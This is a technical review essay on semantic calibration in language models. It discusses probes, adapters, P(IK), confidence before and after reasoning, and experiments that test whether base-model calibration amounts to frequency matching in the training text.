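For every question, they sampled 50 responses from the base model and reduced each to its final answer, such as "10". They then trained the adapter to produce these answers directly after the question, going through the data once. If 35 of the 50 responses ended in 10, the adapter saw that question followed by "10" 35 times. Since it trains with cross-entropy, its loss on that question is lowest when it gives 10 a probability of 70%. In the chain-of-thought configurations, the adapter never sees the working and has to predict where it would have led. The researchers kept 2,000 questions out of training to measure how well each adapter did:

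gap = adapter's loss − semantic entropy of the base model's answers

No predictor can have an average loss below the entropy of what it predicts, so a gap of zero means the adapter has learned the answer distribution perfectly. For the ten answers about France, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 nats. An adapter that gave the three distinct answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have a loss of 0.89 and a gap of 0.09. An adapter that predicted the answers poorly might give each of the three only 5%, for a loss of 3.00 and a gap of 2.19.

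The probe needs no answer key, so a developer could in principle run it on questions nobody has answered yet and get some indication of whether to trust the model's agreement on them.

### Fifteen points in two groups

The configurations with small gaps also had small calibration errors, as the theory predicts. The chain-of-thought configurations had large gaps and large errors, as did the exception mentioned earlier, the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in full sentences.

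That small model is the most informative point in the experiment, though it is only one case. Without it, the gap would only separate chain-of-thought from direct answers, and response length would do that equally well. Going by style alone, we would have expected the small model to be well calibrated, but the adapter had difficulty predicting its answers, which correctly indicated that it wasn't.

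The short-answer configurations add less evidence than they seem to, because the model's immediate reply is already a sample from the distribution that the adapter has to learn, which almost guarantees a small gap. Full sentences are a fairer test because the model writes several words before it reaches the number. With full sentences, four of the five models had small gaps and small errors.

The evidence is also only a correlation, from one dataset and one family of models. Reasoning changes a response's length, its accuracy and how hard its answer is to predict, all at once. Nakkiran and colleagues didn't vary how predictable the answer was while holding length and accuracy fixed.

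Having base models reason about trivia before answering could separate the effect of foresight from that of length. A model can probably predict its answer about the capital of France before it writes a paragraph of reasoning. It should therefore stay calibrated if calibration depends on foresight, but become less calibrated if length is the cause. The survey includes no such runs.

### Predicting success without predicting the answer

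In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make a related prediction, called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and checked them against the answer key. If 20 were right, the training data contained that question 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They added an output to the model that gives a probability at the end of the question, and trained the whole network along with it.

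After training on TriviaQA, their larger models gave very well-calibrated predictions for new trivia questions. The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC for separating questions it would mostly get right from the rest. The task in LAMBADA is to predict the last word of a passage.

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 |
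| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The GSM8K row is the most relevant here because the sampled solutions included reasoning. Before it began reasoning, the model had to predict whether its solution would be correct. Its predictions were better than chance, but much worse than on trivia. Some of the shortfall must come from the training data, which had no GSM8K problems. Calibration was also often poor on unfamiliar tasks. On GSM8K, the model trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident, and the one with broader training was overconfident.

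Such predictions may reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than what a particular model can answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different pretraining text. On trivia questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On questions that only B got right, A's was 0.41 and B's was 0.48. Each model's predictions therefore partly reflected its own abilities, but the effect was only about six percentage points.

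P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

But predicting success is different from predicting an answer. A student can be sure of getting a long multiplication right without knowing the product. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 picks any number in that range at random, and is right about three times in four. Its P(IK) should be about 0.75, although its semantic confidence would be close to 0.01. Training a model to predict P(IK) also requires an answer key, so calibration learned this way did not emerge from pretraining.

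*Semantic Entropy Probes* comes closer to the adapter experiment because its training doesn't require correct answers. The researchers recorded a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes, at the last token of the prompt. They also sampled ten answers and computed their semantic entropy. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from the hidden state alone whether the entropy would be high or low.

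It did this well for several models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families, on four sets of factual and reading questions. When the classifier instead read the hidden state at the end of the answer, AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95, and the results from the prompt alone were only slightly worse. The highest values came partly from a shortcut in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Many of these are yes-or-no questions, which have low entropy because they allow few different answers, so a classifier can do well just by recognising them.

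So before a model writes anything, its internal state contains information about how much its answers will vary. The theory requires this information, but it also requires information about where each possible next token would lead, which the classifiers didn't test for. The answers were also no longer than a sentence, and none of the questions required mathematical reasoning, so the results cover only the conditions in which base models are calibrated anyway.

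### When the answer becomes readable

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained small adapters to predict a model's final answer from its hidden state at each point in its reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B and a seven-billion-parameter model they had trained by reinforcement learning to solve the test tasks.

In one task, Parity, the models determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence by counting in writing. The adapters did no better than chance at predicting a model's final answer until shortly before the count ended. The table gives the average probability they assigned to that answer at the last few steps; chance is 0.5.

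| Steps before the best reading | Specially trained model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

On questions about general knowledge and common sense, the adapters picked up a rough signal within the first few tokens. This signal was less accurate than the same model's answers without reasoning, and Xu and colleagues interpret it as a vague impression rather than a worked-out plan. It was still useful for deciding when to skip the reasoning. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B could answer 16% of the common-sense questions and 12% of the MMLU questions immediately, with almost no loss of accuracy. The rule never skipped the reasoning on Parity.

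This contrast fits the explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose but doesn't confirm it for their models. Xu and colleagues tested post-trained models and didn't measure semantic calibration. All their tasks had a small, fixed set of possible answers, including GSM8K, which they converted to multiple choice.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar difference in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On easy MMLU questions that mainly test recall, they could use a probe to read the final answer from the model's internal activity long before the written reasoning revealed it. On difficult GPQA questions, the answer seemed to depend more on the reasoning. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

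When a question has only two possible answers, a researcher can look for signs that the model has chosen one before it starts reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) takes the model's activity at the colon after "Let's think step by step" and averages it separately for questions that the model goes on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the paper tests whether the model's activity along that direction predicts its eventual answers to new questions. Success would be weak evidence that a model can foresee its answers on GSM8K, because predicting one of two answers is far easier than predicting an arbitrary number.

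Probes of this kind can also mislead, because a hidden state just before the word "Paris" has to contain whatever the model needs to write "Paris", even if that is not its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) distinguished the model's final answer from the candidate it is about to mention, using artificial puzzles in which the model considers several named candidates. At the token just before the reasoning mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. At the same token, a probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, little better than the 19% expected from guessing.

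In those puzzles, the probe predicted the final answer no better than chance at the end of the prompt or halfway through the reasoning. It was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, and 86% of the time one token before. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a different kind of probe, however, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. They caution that a probe may miss information that is there, although on the puzzles their probe did detect an artificial answer signal that they planted at a tenth of its full strength.

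Qwen3.5-4B solved the puzzles correctly in 98.7% of attempts, so its answers must have agreed almost perfectly and would have passed a test of semantic calibration. Yet the probe detected no sign of the answer in advance. This is consistent with the theory, because Nakkiran and colleagues argue that foresight is sufficient for calibration, not that it is necessary.

A model may also have partial foresight before its answer is readable. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined hidden states early in the reasoning, before any answer appeared. With question difficulty taken into account, these states added little to predictions of which questions a model would get right, but they could help distinguish successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same question. A model would need a similar signal to favour reasoning chains that lead to its usual answer, though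 this study predicted correctness rather than agreement with that answer.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives direct evidence that models sometimes choose a word to suit a later one. Qwen3 models can represent a word such as "accountant" before writing it, and this representation causes them to write "an" instead of "a". The ability grew with model size between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. Foresight over a few words would be enough for a one-sentence answer but not for a page of algebra. The growth with size may also help explain why only the smallest Qwen2.5 model had trouble with full sentences.

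### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model has more information about its answer after reasoning than before, so it may be reasonable for its confidence to change. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidence should also measure different things at these two points. A model's confidence before reasoning should be the chance that it will solve the problem, and its confidence afterwards should be the chance that the particular answer it reached is correct.

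Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. Before reasoning, its confidence should be 0.6 on every attempt. After reasoning, it should ideally be close to 1 on the six successful attempts and close to 0 on the other four. If the four wrong answers all differ, the correct answer is the most common one, and the semantic confidence is also 0.6. Across many questions like this one, a model that stated 60% before reasoning would be perfectly calibrated by Finlay and colleagues' measure, but its semantic confidence would be 0.4 too low as an estimate of whether the most common answer is right, since that answer is always right.

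Finlay and colleagues train a model to state both numbers. In addition to a reward for correct answers, it receives

1 − (p − s)² for its confidence p before reasoning, and
1 − (q − a)² for its confidence q afterwards

where s is the share of attempts at the same problem that succeeded, and a is 1 if this attempt succeeded and 0 if it didn't. On a mathematics dataset, this more than halved the calibration error of a seven-billion-parameter model compared with the best method that trains only one confidence. Accuracy stayed within 2.1 percentage points of the best. A 30-billion-parameter model also had the lowest error of the methods tested on that dataset, and the benefits carried over to GPQA and TriviaQA.

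These results can't be compared with the chain-of-thought errors in the survey. Finlay and colleagues evaluated the confidence percentages that models wrote after being trained, using correct answers, to improve them. The survey measured agreement among answers from models without such training. Their work shows that a model can learn to report useful confidence both before and after reasoning, but it isn't evidence that pretraining alone produces this ability.

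### Longer reasoning budgets

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that reasoning beyond a certain length makes calibration worse. In their account, a model settles on a hypothesis early, and what it writes afterwards tends to support that hypothesis, so its confidence keeps rising whether or not the hypothesis is true. They predict that calibration error first falls and then rises as the model is allowed more tokens.

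Their data don't show this. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 47 trick questions and budgets of roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens for reasoning, and asked it to state its confidence. The calibration error fell from 0.104 at 128 tokens to 0.050 at 512 and 0.015 at 2,048. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that this doesn't match a simple U-shape. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. By their definitions, the calibration error can't be smaller than that difference, so the two sets of figures can't both be correct. Only 574 of 1,368 calls to the two models in the study produced a usable response, and the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, has results only without reasoning. The study is too weak to settle the question.

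Even a reliable version of this experiment would not measure semantic confidence. Suppose a model settles on the right hypothesis in 60% of its attempts and on a wrong one in the other 40%, and never switches. With a longer budget, it might state 95% confidence every time, but its semantic confidence, the share of answers that agree, would still be 60%.

Most tokens in a long chain are easy to predict and carry little information about the result, which weakens confidence measures computed from token probabilities along the chain. Xu and colleagues found that such measures predict errors better when they use only the 100 least certain tokens. For Qwen3-32B, this raised the average AUROC of one measure from 0.72 to 0.78. But *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that, on the chains it examined, much of what token confidence detects is chain length, because shorter chains are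 more often correct. Counting agreement among final answers avoids this problem, since each chain contributes one vote, whatever its length.

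## Tests of whether calibration is only frequency matching

When base models answer directly, the agreement among their answers roughly matches their accuracy. Two less impressive explanations could account for this result. A model might match its average accuracy without telling easy questions from hard ones, like a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. Or it might repeat each answer about as often as its training text does, so that its confidence reflects how much writers agree rather than how likely the answer is to be true.

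### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose two models are each right on 60% of a set of questions. The first has a confidence of 0.6 on every question. The second has a confidence of 0.9 on half the questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 0.3 on the rest, where it is right 30% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's confidence helps a person decide which answers to check.

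The Brier score can tell them apart. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The constant model scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. The other scores 0.09 on its confident half and 0.21 on the rest, for an average of 0.15. For any perfectly calibrated model,

Brier score = A(1 − A) − V

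where A is the model's overall accuracy and V is the variance of its confidence. V is 0 for the constant model and 0.09 for the other. AUROC also separates them, at 0.5 and 0.81. A study of calibration therefore needs to report at least one of these measures alongside the calibration error.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) compares eight ways of getting a confidence from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, and the one with the lowest calibration error, 0.013, comes close to the constant forecaster. It is labelled PS, presumably Platt scaling, which fits a curve to questions with known answers. Its AUROC is 0.495, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its Brier score is 0.249, almost the same as the 0.25 from stating 50% every time. The method with the highest AUROC, 0.638, has a calibration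 error of 0.242, so choosing by calibration error alone would favour PS over it.

Nakkiran and colleagues summarize each evaluation by its SmoothECE and show discrimination only in the histograms under their reliability diagrams. The reliability curves rule out a strictly constant confidence, which would produce a single point. But the histograms don't give a number that others can compare across models.

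Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) report such numbers for two other model families in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They tested checkpoints (copies saved at different points in pretraining) of the open models Olmo 3 and Marin, with five solved examples in each prompt. They searched for ten high-probability answer strings instead of sampling, grouped the strings with an entailment classifier, and added up the probabilities in each group. They took the largest sum as the model's confidence. This is the semantic confidence defined earlier, except that it omits the probability of strings outside the ten.

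The table gives their results, pooled over the later checkpoints of each model. The last column is A(1 − A), computed from the checkpoints' average accuracy.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Constant forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.884 | 0.140 | 0.234 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 74% | 0.897 | 0.115 | 0.194 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 74% | 0.903 | 0.112 | 0.193 |
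| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 76% | 0.873 | 0.120 | 0.185 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 84% | 0.886 | 0.090 | 0.133 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 86% | 0.893 | 0.081 | 0.120 |

In every row the Brier score is about a third or more below the constant forecaster's. The models are also reasonably well calibrated, with calibration errors from about 0.02 to 0.07. Wang and colleagues averaged these errors over checkpoints instead of pooling the checkpoints, so that overconfidence at one couldn't cancel underconfidence at another. The survey by Nakkiran and colleagues included neither model family.

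The constant forecaster is therefore not a plausible explanation of how base models behave on factual questions. The other explanation is harder to dismiss, partly because the theory of semantic calibration implies a version of it.

### What it would mean to match frequencies

Nakkiran and colleagues theorize that models should match the distribution of text, which they call the "true distribution", on every feature that is easy to learn. They also describe calibration as one way to measure how close a model's distribution is to that of its pretraining data. How well a model is calibrated to the truth therefore depends on how accurate that text is.

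A model that only matches frequencies gives each answer to a question in proportion to how often that answer appears in its training text. On questions where 70% of the text favours one answer, the model's confidence in that answer is 0.7. The model is calibrated on these questions if the favoured answer is true for 70% of them, underconfident by 0.25 if it is true for 95%, and overconfident by 0.2 if it is true for only half. Frequency matching therefore produces calibration only if the share of writers who agree on an answer matches how often such answers are true, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

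Simple counting also fits badly with the results on SimpleQA. Writers rarely disagree about who won a given scientific prize in a given year, so a model that only counted answers in its training text would have nearly full confidence whenever the text contained one. But calibrated base models have low confidence in most SimpleQA answers, probably because of imperfect memory rather than disagreement in the text.

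A broader kind of frequency matching is consistent with calibration. Suppose a model retains only that a prizewinner was a French chemist working in the 1920s. It might divide its answers among several names according to how often each goes with such a description, even if no page about the prize mentions any name but the winner's. Over many such questions, the model's answers will be right about as often as their probabilities imply. The model is then matching frequencies across questions that look alike to it, rather than within the text about one question.

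I find it hard to say how this broader matching differs from well-judged uncertainty, and the theory gives no reason to expect more than matching. The evidence can at least show whether base models only count stored answers and what happens when their training text is wrong.

### TruthfulQA as the critical case

*TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced 817 questions in 38 categories, designed to draw out popular misconceptions. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that these falsehoods appear frequently in training data, which makes the questions relevant to frequency matching. One question, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), asks whether tap water is safe to drink. The correct option is that it depends on where you are, and the wrong ones are a flat yes and a flat no.

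The original tests covered mostly pretrained models, including GPT-3, and graded free-form answers. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to be less truthful, as we would expect if they match the text more closely and so reproduce its mistakes more faithfully. But the tests measured accuracy, and an inaccurate model can still be calibrated if its answers vary enough.

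If a model simply counts how often answers appear in its training text, its sampled answers to the dataset's questions should agree more often than they are true. For example, if 70% of the text on some subject repeats a misconception, the model's top answer will be the misconception, with a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of zero. Finding this pattern would not prove that models count, because the questions were chosen from those that people get wrong, and a model that is calibrated on all questions with 70% agreement can be badly overconfident on such a subset. Good calibration would be more informative, because simple counting could hardly explain why a base model's sampled answers to these questions agreed only as often as they were true.

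For base models, the calibration result to rely on is the good one that Kadavath and colleagues got with lettered options. Larger models did worse in the free-form tests but not in this format. However, listing the options shows the model the true answer, and an exam format is a cue that the popular answer might be wrong. The solved examples that Kadavath and colleagues added to prompts came from the test itself, so any used for TruthfulQA would have shown the model that common beliefs are marked wrong.

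Their result shows that a base model's answers need not follow the most common claim in its training text. The prompt matters because it indicates what kind of text comes next, and quiz answers are more reliable than forum remarks. The result does not show semantic calibration. Testing for that would require repeated free-form answers from base models, and the survey by Nakkiran and colleagues did not include this dataset.

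Results for instruct models are easier to find but easy to misread. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) gives calibration errors between 30% and 47% on TruthfulQA for six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 instruct models. Recalibration using a pretrained model reduced the errors to between 5% and 25%. The recalibrated Qwen2.5 7B has an error of only 6%, but its Brier score is 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. It again looks like the constant forecaster, so the low errors don't establish that the pretrained models had sensible confidences on these questions.

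*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration* has a different problem, which is that its grading on TruthfulQA must have counted nearly every answer as correct. One method in its comparison has a calibration error of 0.989 but an average error rate of under 1%, as measured by its risk–coverage curve. This is possible only if nearly every answer was graded correct and the method gave those answers almost no confidence. Few-shot calibration error for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rises from 0.046 on TriviaQA to 0.386 on TruthfulQA, and given this grading, the TruthfulQA error must come from underconfidence rather than from confidently repeated misconceptions.

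### Contexts that occur only once

A model that predicted text purely by counting would need to have seen the same context several times. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from the fact that nearly all long contexts appear only once in the training data, each with exactly one next word. A model can therefore assign sensible probabilities to several continuations of such a context only by drawing on similar contexts.

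One study trained models on small artificial languages. In one language, each of 800 inputs consists of an identifying number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes. The correct output for a dark red, small circle is the label RED_CIRCLE. The loss treats RED_CIRCLE as equally different from RED_SQUARE and BLUE_STAR, and no input appears with two labels. Early in training, the models nonetheless represented inputs with the same colour or shape as similar. With enough capacity and thousands of passes through the data, this structure faded and the models came to treat all the labels as equally different.

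The networks are tiny, and the experiment didn't measure confidence, but it shows that gradient descent pools information across contexts without repeated counts to learn from. Since language models see most of their text only once, they are probably closer to the early phase than the late one, though this is an extrapolation.

New arithmetic problems provide more direct evidence of the same point, because there are no stored answers to count. As the survey showed, base models that answer immediately are calibrated on mathematics as well as on trivia. The pretraining text may contain some of the test problems and their solutions, and memorizing those solutions would make a model confident and right. But this contamination can't explain why the model's answers to other problems are spread over several wrong numbers to the degree that calibration requires, because answer keys don't list wrong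 numbers in proportion. Contamination could therefore account for the high-confidence end of a reliability curve, but not the rest.

A cleaner test would use problems that rarely, if ever, appear in the training text. For example, a researcher could ask for the products of a few thousand pairs of three-digit numbers, drawn at random from the 810,000 ordered pairs. Some of these products will be in the training text, but for almost any model, most will appear too rarely to give meaningful counts.

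### When the training text disagrees

Frequencies matter when the training text contains conflicting answers. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) wrote short biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of them had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as the university they attended. The researchers continued the pretraining of four small models on this text and trained a second copy of each model on a version without the contradictions.

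For GPT-2 XL, Pham and colleagues then read off the next-word probabilities implied by each layer of the network. Both copies became steadily more certain of the answer until about layer 40 of 48. After that, the entropy of the copy without contradictions kept falling toward 0, while the entropy of the second copy rose toward 1. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, so if they measured entropy in bits, the second copy ended up dividing its probability roughly evenly between the two universities, as a model that only matched frequencies would. The other three models showed the same pattern.

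Pham and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Marjanovic and others, which found that models are more uncertain about disputable real-world facts than about settled ones. So part of a base model's uncertainty reflects disagreement among writers.

However, models don't always assign equal probability to conflicting claims that appear equally often in their training data. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and described each in ten texts. Five texts in one style gave one set of facts, and the other five, in a different style, gave a conflicting set. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these texts, then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

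| Styles compared | Share of facts where the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 64% |
| Scientific report and novel | 62% |
| Newspaper and social media | 61% |
| Good and poor spelling | 60% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50% |
| Social media and novel | 50% |

The test statements were short and plain, but the model favoured newspapers over novels just as strongly when the researchers wrote the statements in the style of a novel. Larger Pythia models favoured newspapers over social media more strongly than smaller ones did.

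To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues attributed claims about fictional people to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some of these people, extra unattributed texts supported one group's claims or the other's. For the rest, each group made one claim, and nothing else in the data showed which was right. The model had no clear preference when the extra texts supported both groups equally, but when they mostly supported one group, it came to favour that group's claims about the remaining people too.

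The model did more than count answers to one question, because for those people each of the two answers appeared once. It had learned how often a source agrees with other sources and applied this to new claims. But that agreement is still a statistic of the text, and it isn't the same as truth. If most sources share a misconception, a model that favors sources that agree with the majority will assign the misconception a higher probability.

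The preference score records only which version had the higher probability, not by how much. A model that gave the newspaper's version 51% every time would score 100%. So the experiment shows that style and track record can affect which version a model prefers, but a model could show all of these preferences while keeping its probabilities fairly close to the counts.

### Does confidence follow what the model knows?

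A subtler way to look well calibrated is to base confidence on popularity. Wang and colleagues observe, citing Mallen and others (2023), that models learn common facts early and keep them but never learn many obscure ones. Confidence based only on how famous a question's subject is could therefore be calibrated and discriminate well. It would pass every test in the first table of this section without reflecting what a particular model has learned.

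Wang and colleagues designed the checkpoint study to detect this. They compared pairs of checkpoints only on questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. For Olmo 3 7B at 40% and 100% of pretraining, 753 of 4,960 TriviaQA questions qualified. The later checkpoint was right on 527 of them and the earlier one on the other 226. The question and the fame of its subject are the same for both checkpoints, so confidence based on the question alone can't indicate which of them is right.

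The table shows how often each kind of confidence was higher for the correct answer than for the incorrect one. Ties count as half, and the figures give equal weight to questions where the later checkpoint improved and questions where it got worse. The figures are converted from the difference scores Wang and colleagues report for TriviaQA.

| Source of confidence | Olmo 3 7B | Marin 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
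|---|---|---|---|
| Each checkpoint's semantic confidence in its own answer | 65% | 63% | 68% |
| An older checkpoint's confidence in those same answers | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| An older checkpoint's confidence in its own answer, reused | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| An adapter trained on these checkpoints with an answer key | 69% | 67% | 69% |

Semantic confidence does better than the 50% that popularity alone would give. When a model's knowledge changes, its confidence tends to change in the right direction.

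The effect is modest, however. An older checkpoint judges later checkpoints' answers almost as well as they do, and slightly better for Marin, even though it lacks what they have since learned. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because wrong answers tend to differ between checkpoints, so even a checkpoint that would have answered wrongly may rate the right answer as more plausible than another checkpoint's wrong answer. Much of what looks like a model's awareness of its own knowledge may be a general ability to recognize plausible answers.

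The reused confidences do not depend on the current model and are useless on the changed questions, yet their AUROC on the full question set is between 0.83 and 0.85. The current models' own confidences reach only 0.88 to 0.90. A high AUROC on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has any access to information about its own knowledge in particular.

The study also can't separate a model's knowledge from how often answers appeared in its training text. Between 40% and 100% of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B went from 2.4 trillion to 5.9 trillion tokens, so a checkpoint that has learned an answer has usually also been trained on more mentions of it. Questions where a model got worse are more useful for separating the two, because the number of times the right answer has appeared can't go down. But a model that only matches frequencies could still change its answer if wrong answers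 had become more common in the meantime.

### Answer frequencies and beliefs about the world

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, object in principle to treating a model's output probabilities as beliefs about the world. They distinguish three distributions that people often confuse: how often writers would say something, how often a good answerer would give it as a response, and how likely it is to be true.

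Imitating text, predicting an outcome and reporting its probability are different tasks, and doing each one correctly can produce different output frequencies. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Writers may mention heads more often than that out of habit, in which case a model that imitates text will also say "heads" more than 60% of the time. Someone trying to predict a toss correctly should say "heads" every time. Only someone asked to report the chance of heads should answer 60%.

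Text also differs from the world in systematic ways. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 study by Paik and others, in which models leaned toward describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 10% said the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced that distribution would say the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten, although the scientific evidence does not support a 10% chance that it is.

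Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, add that even a correct frequency is ambiguous. If half the viewers of a painting report feeling content and half report feeling sad, each may be sure of their answer, or all may be torn between the two. A model that predicts 50–50 is calibrated in both cases. Training on one observed choice at a time can't distinguish them, because the average loss depends only on how often people make each choice. Similarly, an even split over an answer in pretraining text may come from writers who confidently disagree or from writers who are all guessing.

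Wagner and Abend conclude that a model should state probabilities in its output instead of leaving people to infer them from its token probabilities, though they acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated today. They think researchers make a category error when they call instruct models overconfident, because these models have learned to give the best response and so nearly always give the same one.

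That part of the argument is convincing, and it is consistent with the theory's account of why reward training breaks calibration. It is weaker when applied to base models, because Wagner and Abend accept that the distribution of text matches the distribution of events when the text consists of faithful reports by someone who has observed the outcome. An answer key to a trivia quiz is close to such a report, since its author looked up the answers and wrote them down.

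Suppose a base model has to continue such a quiz and can't recall the next answer. Its uncertainty is about what this well-informed author wrote, not about what people believe in general. If the author is nearly always right, a well-calibrated guess about the next line is also a well-calibrated guess about the world. This doesn't require the model to aim at truth or believe anything. The five solved examples in Nakkiran and colleagues' prompts make the text look like this kind of document.

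Wagner and Abend might answer that prompts with solved examples call for responses, and that a good responder always gives its best guess. But this assumes that the responder has to guess. If the text comes from people who know the answers, it contains no guesses for a model to imitate. Which description fits base models better is an empirical question, and the calibration measured on TriviaQA and SimpleQA favours the view that they imitate people who know the answers.

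The reply fails when the text's author is unreliable. On a flat-Earth forum, or where even quiz writers repeat a popular misconception, predicting the text well means predicting false claims.

### Asking for a distribution by name

A model with calibrated answer probabilities might be expected to produce a requested distribution, for instance by saying "heads" in 70% of its replies when told to simulate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 12 models. Each prompt asked for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters, and was sampled 1,000 times independently at temperature 1.

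The original models were generally poor at it. The study labels them "Base", but this only means the checkpoint before the researchers' own fine-tuning. The Gemma and Llama models are explicitly instruct versions. The others are Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which the researchers prompted through a chat template where one existed, with reasoning switched off. The results are therefore not direct evidence about models that have only been pretrained.

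Even for a purely pretrained model, failing to answer uniformly at random when instructed to would not be evidence against semantic calibration. People asked for a random number between 1 and 10 are more likely to say 7 than 1. A model that has learned from such exchanges should also say 7 too often, because the theory predicts that it will match the frequencies in its training text.

The results after fine-tuning are more relevant. In one of their two methods, Baldelli and colleagues drew random numbers from known distributions and trained a small LoRA adapter on them with ordinary cross-entropy. The adapter was trained on one number at a time, never on the distribution itself. The distance between the replies and the requested distribution typically fell by a factor of two to four.

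The improvement extended to 12 kinds of distribution that the researchers had left out of training. One of these had four peaks at locations given in the prompt, while no distribution in the training data had more than one peak inside its range. The model had no stored counts for such a request, so it must have learned something about how a description relates to a set of frequencies. The training sometimes weakened other abilities, especially arithmetic.

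This is a small demonstration that next-token training on individual samples can teach a model to match frequencies it has never seen. It supports the broader kind of matching over simple counting, but the model could read the target distribution in the prompt, whereas a trivia question doesn't include information about how uncertain the model should be.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

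Most of the evidence so far is limited because researchers seldom know how often each answer occurs in the training text. They could control this by writing the text themselves. Li and colleagues and Pham and colleagues did so with biographies, but they measured which answer a model preferred or how uncertain it was, not whether its confidence matched the truth.

A test could use a corpus about 100,000 fictional people, each born in one of two towns. The corpus would mention their birthplaces in registers, which are right 90% of the time, and in letters, which are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. For half of the people, it would also include quiz pages that give the true answer. Researchers would train a model from scratch with ordinary cross-entropy, in a single pass through the text, and then ask it about the other half in the format of the quiz.

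The informative cases are those where the count and the evidence favor different answers. Suppose registers give the correct birthplace 90% of the time and letters 60% of the time, and one register says a person was born in town A while two letters say town B. A model that counts mentions will answer B with 67% confidence. But the chance of seeing these documents is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the person was born in A, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if born in B. The correct confidence is therefore 80% in A, and the model that counts mentions would be right in only 20% of such cases. A constant forecaster would have the same confidence here as when all three documents agree.

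The number of documents about each person should vary independently of the documents' reliability, so that the model can't use fame in place of evidence. Researchers should also train a second model on a corpus that swaps the document sets of half the people. Anything about a name or question that inflates confidence would affect both models equally, while confidence based on evidence would follow the documents to the other person.

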